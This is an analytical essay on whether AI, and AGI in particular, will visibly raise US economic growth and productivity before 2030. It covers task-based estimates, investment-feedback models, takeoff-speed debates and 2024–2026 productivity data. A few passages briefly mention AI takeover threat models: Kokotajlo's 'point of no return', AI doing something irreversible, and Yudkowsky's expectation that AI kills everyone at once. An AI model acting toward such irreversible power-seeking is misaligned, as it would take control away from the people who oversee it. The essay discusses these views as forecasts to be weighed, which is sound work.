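The two estimates differ moderately on each of three inputs, and multiplying the inputs produces a large difference. The 60% comes from research that compared AI with the abilities each job requires, while the 19.9% comes from research on individual tasks. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision at current prices. Aghion and Bunel raised it to 50% because computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year, which would make AI profitable for more tasks over a decade. Their 40% saving takes into account an experiment in which programmers became 56% more productive. Acemoglu left that experiment out because he thought the task was too narrow.

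With other plausible inputs, their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. As a check, they compared AI with earlier technologies and estimated that it would add 1.3 points if it matched electricity in 1920s Europe, or 0.8 points if it matched the American computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s. *AI Economics* (2026) reports a similar range of 0.7 to 1.8 points using inputs from Anthropic's data on how people use its AI.

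None of these estimates describes AGI. The experiments on cost savings tested chatbots and coding assistants from about 2023, which helped people do their work, whereas AGI could do most office work by itself. The estimates also omit AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the biggest flaw in Acemoglu's paper, and argues that AI could double productivity growth just by letting more scientific fields use large amounts of computing to make advances. Aghion and Bunel also left out research, so they called their estimate a lower bound, though they warned that weak competition among AI companies could hold growth back.

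### Feedback from investment

In the task-based calculation, the process stops once businesses have adopted AI and cut their costs, but they could spend some of the gains on more AI. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) models this loop, and anyone can run the model online with their own assumptions.

Spending on chips, data centers and research increases "effective compute", the amount of computing available after adjusting for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do new kinds of tasks and provides more "digital workers" for the tasks it could already do. This raises output, which leaves more money for chips and research.

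Suppose a company pays $10 million for a computer cluster that does office work worth $5 million a year after running costs. The profits pay for a second cluster in two years, and the two together pay for a third one year later. As long as there is equally valuable work for each new cluster, total capacity keeps growing without more people.

*GATE* includes several factors that slow the loop, such as limits on energy and the extra cost of expanding factories and data centers quickly. Other features make fast growth easier. In the standard version, a single planner chooses all investment for the long-run benefit of consumers and knows in advance how AI will develop. Real investors don't know this, so they would probably invest more cautiously, which users can explore by adding uncertainty to the model. The model also omits any shortage of training data and treats the list of tasks in the economy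 as fixed. Because its results depend so much on the settings, *GATE* is more useful for finding which assumptions lead to rapid growth than for predicting when it will happen.

### The tasks that hold up the rest

The growth economist Charles Jones expects the loop to take much longer to speed up the economy. He calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth above the 2% or so that the US has averaged for 150 years. But he argues in *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) that "weak links", the tasks AI still can't do, will slow the acceleration. A modern desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is far less than 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

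A firm that designs bridges might need 50 hours of calculation and 50 hours of site inspection for each one. If AI makes the calculations ten times faster, a bridge takes 55 hours instead of 100, and the same staff can finish 82% more bridges. If AI makes the calculations instant, a bridge takes 50 hours and output doubles. Better calculation can't raise output beyond that, because every bridge still needs 50 hours of inspection.

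Even this doubling requires the people who did the calculations to become inspectors. If they can't, the firm has no more inspection time than before, so it finishes the same number of bridges and half its staff have nothing to do. *GATE* lets users assume either that all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks or that they all leave the labor force.

The maximum gain depends on how much of the work is left for people. Output can rise tenfold if a tenth of the work remains, but by only about 2% if 98% remains. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so on this reasoning an unlimited supply of free software would make the country about 2% richer.

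Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of the whole economy on this idea, fitted it to US history, and found another reason for delay. A firm switches from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later because machines improve faster than workers do, historically by at least 3 percentage points a year. At 3 points a year, a task automated for three years would be only about 9% cheaper than if people still did it. AI may improve much faster than past machines, but the gains would still take time to build up.

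Their results depend heavily on how quickly automation spreads. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites their estimates that AI would make output 4% higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger considers even this too slow and expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

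People with insider timelines have a good reply to part of the bottleneck argument. AGI could do nearly all cognitive work, including deciding what to compute, so it would remove many bottlenecks at about the same time. Those that remained would be mostly physical or legal, such as construction, clinical trials and planning permission. Robots could eventually help with the physical work, but even robots that can work in any factory would add little to GDP until manufacturers had built millions of them.

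Bottlenecks also limit the size of the gain more than its speed. Suppose cognitive work makes up a third of all work and AI takes over all of it within three years. Output could then rise by at most 50%, which is still growth of more than 14% a year. To reach that maximum, everyone displaced would have to find equally productive physical work in the same three years, which is very unlikely.

### What growth above 5% would require

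Apart from 2021, when it rebounded from the pandemic, the US economy has not grown by more than 5% in any year since 1984. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected growth of 2% in the slow scenario, which is a reasonable estimate of growth with little contribution from AI. AI would have to add more than 3 percentage points a year to that baseline to push growth above 5%.

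The task-based formula gives a rough idea of how fast adoption would have to be. Extra growth each year is the share of the country's work newly handed to AI, multiplied by the saving in labor costs and by labor's 57% share of total costs. In the survey's rapid scenario, the share of working hours assisted by AI rises from 3% in 2024 to 24% in 2030, or about 3.5 percentage points a year. The table compares that pace with faster ones, using a 40% saving for AI that helps people work, as in Aghion and Bunel's estimate, and a 90% saving for AI that does the work almost unaided.

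| Share of work newly handed to AI each year | Saving in labor costs | Extra growth | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 40% | 0.8 points | 2.8% |
| 3.5% | 90% | 1.8 points | 3.8% |
| 6% | 90% | 3.1 points | 5.1% |
| 14% | 40% | 3.2 points | 5.2% |

The first row is within half a percentage point of the economists' forecast of 3.3%, so their expectations for growth and adoption are fairly consistent. The second row shows that replacing today's assistants with something like AGI would not raise growth to 5% unless businesses adopted it almost twice as fast as economists expect. At 6% a year, AI would take over work equivalent to about 10 million jobs every year.

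The formula also assumes that displaced workers find other work of equal value. If they stay unemployed, AI only replaces what they used to produce, and GDP barely grows. Amodei's combination of 5–10% growth and 10% unemployment therefore requires AI to do much more work than the displaced workers did, and customers to want the additional output. It also requires enough chips and electricity to run that much AI, and few bottlenecks in the rest of the economy.

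For all this to happen before 2030, AI that can do most office work would probably have to be on sale by early 2028 to give businesses time to adopt it. Automating AI research could make such AI available sooner. Investment could also supply some of the growth, because building data centers adds to GDP before the AI inside them replaces any workers.

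## Could AGI arrive before the statistics move?

A company could build AGI this decade without pushing growth above 5% before 2030, either because it finished in 2029 or because it kept the system for its own research. AI researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether the economy would change noticeably before AGI arrived.

### Christiano's case for early economic effects

The argument was originally about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from little influence on the world to overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had classified takeoffs by how long they last, from minutes or days (fast) to decades or centuries (slow). In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using economic growth instead. By his definition, as quoted by AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year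 doubling. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow far faster than it ever has.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that anyone able to build extremely powerful AI could have built a somewhat worse version earlier, with almost as large an impact. So AI that can raise annual growth to perhaps 50% should come before AI that can double output in a year, and he thought it would probably come years earlier. He believed most technologies had developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

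The best objection Christiano knew of was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, but they can't do science. If AI just short of AGI were similarly limited, it would be worth little, and economic growth would not speed up before AGI arrived. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas companies train AI to be useful. The commercial success of chatbots and coding assistants since then supports his reply.

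On his view, if world output first doubled within a single year in 2031, it would already have to have doubled between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, or earlier. If growth were still 3% in 2027, it would then have to average about 25% a year for the next three years. But the definition is about output, and AGI could exist for several years before output doubled in a single year.

Steady progress in AI can also show up suddenly in GDP. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* considers a simple economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and AI output triples every year. The table shows this case, with human output constant and AI output starting at 1.2% of it.

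| Year | AI output relative to human output at year's end | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 300% | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this example is very close to Christiano's boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If the fifth year were 2033, AI would add about 2 percentage points to growth in 2029. In 2028, the year before the table starts, it would add only 0.8 points, which could be mistaken for normal growth in a good year. In practice, the tasks AI still couldn't do would also hold growth down.

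### Kokotajlo's reply

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo objected to using economic growth to predict when powerful AI will arrive. He disagreed with people who had told him that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 must also give 8% world economic growth almost a 50% chance by 2025.

His argument concerns the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time. Either could therefore come first, and anyone who expects them to happen at the same time needs to explain why.

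Kokotajlo described several ways growth could come second. New AI is often expensive at first, and a system that cost a million dollars a day to run could be a valuable adviser to a political faction but too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market. Or there might be a "sonic boom" in research, with AI improving so quickly that much more powerful systems exist by the time the first ones have raised growth. He also noted that European empires controlled most of the Americas and the oceans by 1700, while world growth took off only around 1850. He conceded that the analogy was imperfect and that growth might still come first.

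AGI exists as soon as someone builds it, so the only question is whether weaker AI will already have raised growth by then. Kokotajlo considered the objection that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so some extra growth should come before AI becomes dangerous. He replied that raising growth might require automating around 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI could probably do something irreversible too.

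This reply is more convincing about explosive growth than about modest growth. Kokotajlo later clarified that he meant growth of 9% a year or more. Adoption at the slow pace economists expect could still add almost a percentage point to annual growth. His argument therefore allows for smaller economic effects before AGI, which official statistics could plausibly detect before 2030.

Kokotajlo's essay did not persuade Christiano. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano expected companies to turn AI into products much faster than earlier technologies, which would leave months or years to deploy each version before a much better one replaced it. Given ordinary growth figures, someone who is confident that AI will affect the economy gradually should conclude that AGI is further away. Someone confident that AGI is near should instead conclude that its effects will be sudden, as Kokotajlo mostly has.

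### Automating AI research first

Several of the earliest insider forecasts of AGI depend on something like Kokotajlo's sonic boom. In this scenario, a company trains a model and gives it to its own researchers, who use it to write code, run experiments and find more efficient ways to train AI. The next model arrives sooner and is better at research. After several rounds, the company has AGI while its customers are still working out how to use a much earlier model.

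Suppose businesses take three years to make full use of a new model. If a better one comes out every year, the productivity figures will reflect AI that is three generations old, or nine generations old if automated research cuts the time between models to four months.

The amount of warning also depends on the size of the gap between useful AI and AGI. Tom Davidson's best guess in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the gap would last four years, long enough for many businesses to adopt the weaker AI. If automated research raised growth to a hundredfold each year, the gap would last only two years.

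### Evidence from AI companies

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research is done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, with six levels ranging from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

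In an index that Anthropic compiled from its own records, including Slack messages, AI at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close human direction. None of the work reached the top level, where AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use by itself.

These percentages don't measure speed. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 35% faster. The gain would be larger if AI also helped with the rest, and smaller if people had to spend time checking its output. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes so much code.

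Anthropic's August risk report said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast overall, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's later estimate for October is compatible with this, because the part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI would by itself bring progress to only about 1.8 times the historical rate. METR's range included a true doubling, but an estimate for one month can't establish that a doubling will last.

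Anthropic has described three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, people continue to set the direction, but AI lets a company of 100 do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI improves itself without people. Anthropic places itself in the second, which could produce AGI quickly even without full self-improvement.

### Whether the research loop can sustain itself

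AI could double the speed of research without causing progress to keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power fixed. In the paper's basic model, better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They directly make new discoveries easier or harder, and they make AI more capable, which helps researchers find further improvements.

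The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if:

direct effect of algorithms on discovery + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. This directly raises the pace of discovery by 0.4%. It also raises AI capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability raises the pace of discovery by another 1%. In total, the pace rises by 0.4% + 0.5 × 1%, or 0.9%. That is less than the 1% gain in efficiency, so the percentage growth in efficiency gradually slows. If each 1% of capability raised the pace of discovery by 1.4% instead, the total would be 1.1%, and growth would speed up.

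To apply the model to real data, Cunningham and his coauthors measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. They found that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point improvement would make research 2.4 times as productive, but that still wouldn't offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They stress that the data are poor, and they think the gain per point has been rising.

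This is evidence against a runaway acceleration today, but AGI could arrive early without one. Companies add staff and computing power every year, and a 9% return speeds up their progress. The finding matters most for scenarios in which better software alone takes AI from its present level to AGI within months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is more open to a runaway acceleration, but says it requires rapid improvement in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it produces with a given amount of computing power. If AI learns more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. If it only becomes more efficient, the speed at which people do the remaining tasks still limits progress.

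In Tadepalli's main estimate, each doubling of total research effort raises efficiency by 1.07 doublings, just above the 1.0 needed, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The return for capability is much higher, at 3.45. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations, but the model gives no date for it, only what would eventually happen if current relationships continued. The 49% may also be too high, since the model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments. An about even chance of runaway acceleration in the long run is consistent with the finding that one has not yet begun.

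### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the pace of economic change depends much more on adoption than on laboratory discoveries. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from spreading those products through the economy, which they expect to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

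Their main historical example is the electric motor, which did little for factories until owners redesigned buildings and production around it. They also argue that AI must become very reliable before people can trust it with high-stakes work, and that this takes long real-world experience, as it has for self-driving cars. Test scores can mislead because they omit much of what makes a job difficult, so an AI that passes the bar exam may still be a poor lawyer.

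The research-first path has a problem if AI can learn some skills only through real-world use, because a company can't develop those skills by automating its own research. It might end up with an AI that is outstanding at AI research but mediocre at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, perhaps because of a lack of suitable training data.

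*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for full automation of labor was 2116. Sarma and colleagues interpret the second date as including time for deployment. However, the survey asked when full automation would be feasible and told respondents not to consider adoption, so slow adoption cannot explain most of the 69-year gap.

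At Anthropic, the share of research led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which is evidence that adoption can be fast. But Anthropic is close to an ideal customer, because its staff understand the technology and can test much of Claude's work by running the code. A bank or hospital would probably adopt AI more slowly.

Electricity may also be a poor guide to AGI. If a system could use a computer as well as a remote employee can, it could work with a company's existing software and procedures, so managers would have less to redesign. They would still have to decide who was responsible for its mistakes.

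Narayanan and Kapoor don't forecast growth or unemployment for particular years, but their argument implies that both will stay within their usual range through 2029, as businesses gradually adopt AI and people spend more of their time supervising it. Many research-first forecasts also imply ordinary figures for most of that period, so GDP can do little to settle the dispute. Data on the automation of AI research would be more useful. Sarma and colleagues consider such automation the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

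### Where research-first timelines predict early signs

Whether the statistics move before AGI arrives depends largely on what a company does with its earlier models. If it sells each one, as leading companies generally do now, the effects should appear first in software. AI that is good at improving algorithms should also be good at other programming, and Cunningham and colleagues think even a narrow acceleration could extend to coding and mathematics. Even in *AI 2027*, a research-first scenario, companies almost stop hiring new programmers by mid-2027. Healthy hiring of junior programmers in 2028 would therefore be evidence against that scenario, even if its supporters never expected GDP to change by then.

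A company might instead reserve scarce chips for research. Its sales could then be disappointing while its AI improved rapidly, and productivity elsewhere would barely change. But the company would need even more chips, buildings and electricity, so investment should be heavy in this scenario. Investors would also have to be willing to fund research that brings in little immediate revenue.

If the acceleration stays narrow, national statistics may not change at all. But AGI won't have arrived either, because AGI has to be good at nearly all cognitive work. A forecaster who explains unchanged statistics this way also needs to explain how narrow abilities will become broad ones.

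Some AGI forecasts predict no early signs in growth or jobs. A government could take over the leading projects and keep their AI secret, or a single breakthrough could turn AI of little economic value into AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the sudden-breakthrough view, has said he mainly expects growth of about 5% a year until AI kills everyone at once. Ordinary statistics can't count against such forecasts. But AI well short of AGI is already valuable, which is a problem for the sudden-breakthrough version.

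Research-first timelines mostly delay the economic effects. If a company reached AGI in 2027 and put it on sale by early 2028, some effect on office work should be visible in 2029. The statistics would remain ordinary throughout 2029 only if the company withheld AGI or charged too much for most uses, or if customers were slow to adopt it.

### Three kinds of insider timeline

Forecasts of broad labor replacement, such as Amodei's jobs forecast, predict that businesses will replace office workers on a large scale before 2030, which should raise output per hour whether or not those workers find other jobs. Research-first forecasts, such as those of the AI Futures Project, predict that the largest early changes will happen inside AI companies. A third kind combines early AGI with slow adoption. Amodei describes one such case, which he considers unlikely, in which revenues lag powerful AI by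 five years.

No insider has published a full set of predictions, so the ones below are rough inferences from these forecasts and from the arithmetic of growth. They assume no recession or other major shock unrelated to AI.

| US statistic, 2027–2029 | Broad labor replacement | Research first | Capable AI with slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Above 5% in at least one year, unless many displaced workers stay unemployed | 2–3% until AGI is on sale, then rising | 2–3.5% |
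| Labor productivity growth | Well above normal by 2029 | Near normal overall, faster in software | Normal or slightly higher |
| Unemployment rate | Rising toward 10%, unless displaced workers quickly find other jobs | 4–5% until AGI is on sale, then possibly higher | 4–6% |
| Entry-level office employment | Steep falls across many occupations | Falls first among programmers | Weak hiring in some occupations |
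| Investment in chips and data centers | Very high | Very high, even if AI sales are modest | High at first, but may fall if sales disappoint |

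## Has US productivity growth risen, and is AI the reason?

US labor productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before it, but only at about its long-run average rate. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures that ANI (2026) reported on November 5. The average since 1947 is 2.1%. AI has probably contributed to the faster growth, but productivity grew most in 2024, when businesses still used very little AI.

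### The official record

In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, or about 0.9% in three months. Output grew at a 3.7% rate with almost no increase in hours worked. A single quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change because quarterly growth varies so much. It reached 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, then dropped to 1.6% and 0.8% in the next two quarters, according to the September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a comparison that smooths out these swings.

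Early estimates also change. BLS first estimated productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8%, cut the estimate to 0.3% in June (Quartz, 2026), and had raised it back to 0.8% by September. Annual figures are steadier. The table's 2024 and 2025 figures for output, hours and labor productivity are BLS's September estimates.

| Year | Output | Hours worked | Labor productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
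| 2021 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| 2022 | 2.5% | 4.0% | −1.5% | −1.1% |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 2.9% | −0.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that measured labor and capital do not explain, has been slowing. The figures up to 2024 come from the St. Louis Fed's FRED data series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gave a first estimate of 0.8% for 2025, which the bureau has since raised to 0.9%.

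The first estimate also shows roughly where the growth in output per hour came from. Capital grew by 2.7% in 2025, and labor input, which accounts for workers' skills as well as their hours, grew by 1.1%. Their weighted average grew by 1.7%, so capital's weight must have been about three-eighths. Hours rose by only about 0.4%, so extra capital per hour added about 0.9 percentage points to labor productivity growth. A more skilled workforce added about 0.4 points, and TFP added the remaining 0.8.

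More than half of the growth in output per hour came from equipment, software and skills. AI could have contributed to the growth in capital, because BLS counts computers and purchased software as capital. It could even have raised measured skill, since BLS judges skill largely by age and education, and a company that stops hiring beginners ends up with an older workforce. But if AI were already letting businesses produce much more with the same resources, total factor productivity (TFP) growth should be rising.

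TFP can also change for reasons unrelated to technology. It jumped by 3.9% in 2021, when businesses were reopening, and fell the next year. A restaurant that fills its empty tables produces more with the same kitchen, even if its methods haven't improved. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version of TFP that tries to remove these swings, using changes in hours per worker as a sign of how intensively businesses are using their staff and equipment. A cruder method is to average the BLS figures over several years, which gives TFP growth of about 1.3% a year for both 2021–2025 and 2023–2025.

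That is close to what economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected without assuming anything about AI. They forecast that TFP growth would average 1.2% over 2025–2029. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, they expected 2.0%. After 0.9% in 2025, TFP growth would have to average about 2.3% over the remaining four years to reach 2.0% for the whole period.

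### The dispute over 2025

In February 2026, before BLS had published any full-year productivity figure for 2025, two well-known economists disagreed about whether the data showed an effect from AI. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes both positions.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, based his case on a revision to the jobs figures. BLS had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, down from 1.46 million added in 2024. Forecasts still put fourth-quarter economic growth at 3.7%, so he inferred that output per hour had risen. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade.

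His article in the Financial Times called this a "take-off". In his view, businesses had finished much of their early AI investment and were moving into a "harvest phase", the rising part of the productivity J-curve. He added that confirming a long-term trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", adapting a remark about computers by the economist Robert Solow. Slok saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies. He accepted that a J-curve might be delaying the effects, but thought there might equally be no such delay.

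Three weeks later, BLS published its first estimate in the March edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026), putting growth at 2.2%, half a point below Brynjolfsson's figure. Part of the gap may come from the choice of dates. BLS got 2.2% by comparing average productivity in 2025 with the 2024 average, whereas comparing only the last quarters of the two years gave 2.8%.

| Estimate of growth in 2025 | Whole year compared with 2024 | Fourth quarter compared with a year earlier |
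|---|---|---|
| BLS, March 2026 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| BLS, September 2026 | 2.1% | 2.5% |

If Brynjolfsson meant growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, his 2.7% was an accurate forecast of the first official figure. It looks slightly high today because the economy was weaker than forecasters thought. In March, BLS estimated that business output had grown at a 2.6% rate in the fourth quarter, but by September it had cut this estimate to 1.3%.

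Brynjolfsson was right that the jobs revision would raise measured productivity. BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised productivity growth for 2024 from 2.8% to 3.0%. The effect was bound to be small because the revision removed 403,000 jobs from the 2025 estimate, about 0.25% of the roughly 159 million US payroll jobs.

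By every official estimate, productivity grew less in 2025 than in 2024, which Brynjolfsson's comparison with the previous decade also hid. It grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the additional data he asked for show a steady growth rate. Slok's remark has held up better for the economy as a whole than for the technology industry.

### Growth before widespread AI use

The pandemic distorted the figures, so it is hard to tell when productivity growth improved. Sandy Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dated the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and calculated that productivity grew 2.7% a year from then until the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only about a month earlier, at the end of November 2022, so the timing might seem to suggest that AI was the cause.

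But a chatbot a few weeks old could not have changed how most businesses worked. In September 2023, fewer than 4% of US firms told the Census Bureau they were using AI to produce goods or services. Some employees used AI without their managers' knowledge, but even in 2024, generative AI assisted with only about 3% of working hours, according to an estimate the Forecasting Research Institute gave its survey participants.

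The starting date also makes growth look faster than it was. Productivity fell in 2022, so a calculation that begins at the end of that year starts from a low point. In the annual BLS figures, growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2022 to 2025, but only 1.4% from 2021 to 2025. The Productivity Institute (2026) found a similar difference in data up to the third quarter of 2025, with growth of 2.0% a year since the end of 2019 and 1.3% since early 2021.

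Lockdowns explain much of this. Restaurants and hotels, where output per hour is low, laid off many workers in 2020, which raised the national average. The average fell again when they rehired. The 2.2% figure is the best single measure of the recent trend because it starts from the end of 2019, before the lockdowns.

Daron Acemoglu's task-based formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI could have added to US productivity by 2024. With AI assisting 3% of working hours, the 27% saving in labor costs that he used gives a total gain of about 0.5%, and the 40% saving that Aghion and Bunel used gives 0.7%. If those gains arrived over 2023 and 2024, AI added roughly 0.2 to 0.35 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

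Productivity growth averaged 2.5% in those two years, one percentage point above its 2007–2019 rate. On these assumptions, AI accounted for at most about a third of the difference. Even a third may be too high, because the formula assumes that employees spent all the time they saved producing something else.

AI use has grown since 2024, so its contribution to productivity growth should have grown too, but total productivity growth fell from 3.0% to a little over 2%. AI's contribution could still have grown if other influences weakened. Companies may also have spent more staff time reorganizing their work, which lowers measured productivity at first. Still, anyone who credits AI with most of the growth in 2024 has to explain the slowdown.

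### The technology industry

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be largest where people use it most. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It reports that, since generative AI appeared, productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software publishers, telephone companies, broadcasters, film studios and data-processing firms.

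In February, Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics similarly noted that output in information and communication technology had risen in the third quarter of 2025 even though employment had fallen. He thought earlier job cuts in these industries probably came from overhiring during the pandemic, but the cuts had continued while business boomed. He concluded, as Ma reported, that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth".

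This is the best evidence in the official data that AI is the reason, but a technology company can become more productive by selling AI as well as by using it. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees rents out computing power for AI, and rising demand doubles its sales. If it needs only a few dozen extra technicians to run the new machines, its output per hour almost doubles. This could happen even if none of its employees used AI in their work and its customers' productivity hadn't changed.

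The information sector is also too small to raise national productivity much by itself. It produces roughly 5% of GDP, or about 7% of nonfarm business output. If AI made the sector's productivity grow 5 percentage points a year faster, national productivity growth would rise by about 0.35 points. The sector's productivity would have to grow 10 points a year faster to account for the whole 0.7-point increase from the 2007–2019 rate.

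Manufacturing is a useful comparison because chatbots and coding assistants are less helpful on a production line than in an office. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.5% a year since 2019, compared with 2.1% for all nonfarm businesses, according to BLS's September figures. The gap was almost as wide from 2007 to 2019, before generative AI existed, when the rates were 0.1% and 1.5%. BLS warns that it measures output differently in the two series, so small changes in the gap mean little.

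Better evidence would come from law, accounting, advertising and other industries that use AI heavily but don't sell it. If productivity rose faster than usual in those industries but not in hotels and construction, demand for computing power could not explain the faster growth.

### Weak hiring, immigration and new businesses

Employers added few workers in 2025 and have been cautious since. In September 2026 they hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million, both little changed from the month before. Weak hiring raises productivity automatically as long as output keeps growing. Companies could keep output growing with few new workers by using AI, by making fuller use of the large workforces they had hired in 2021 and 2022, or by asking existing staff to work harder.

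Lower immigration may also have raised average productivity. Net immigration fell sharply in 2025, and many recent immigrants work in low-wage industries. Suppose 90 people each produce $100 of output an hour and ten each produce $40, for an average of $94. If two of the ten leave the country, the average rises to about $95, an increase of more than 1%, although nobody has become more productive and the economy is smaller. The real effect must have been much smaller, because the people involved were a far smaller share of the workforce. Lower immigration also can't explain the strong growth of 2024, which followed several years of high immigration.

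A boom in new businesses fits that earlier period better. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and about 5.5 million in 2023, according to the Census Bureau. Most new businesses stay tiny or close, but a few grow quickly, introduce better methods and take customers from less efficient competitors. This usually takes several years, so companies founded in 2020 and 2021 could have been raising productivity by 2023 and 2024. Nobody has shown that they caused most of the improvement, but their timing matches it at least as well as AI's does.

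Labor's share of business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay rose only 1.0% over the year after inflation, about half as fast as productivity. Both changes would be expected if machines were replacing workers, but labor's share was falling long before generative AI, and it also drops when companies raise prices faster than wages.

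More than one of these causes could be operating at once, and researchers can't separate them using national totals. They need evidence from the firms and workers who use AI.

### Evidence from executives and programmers

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, asked almost 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI in their companies. Around 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% of firms reported that it had affected neither their productivity nor their employment over the previous three years.

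If the firms that saw an effect produce a fifth of all output, their productivity would have to rise by an extra 3.5% a year to lift national productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points. A few companies may have managed this. Brynjolfsson says he has found "a small cohort of power users" who use AI agents to finish whole projects in hours instead of weeks. But a group that makes up 1% of the economy would have to double its productivity to raise the national level by 1%.

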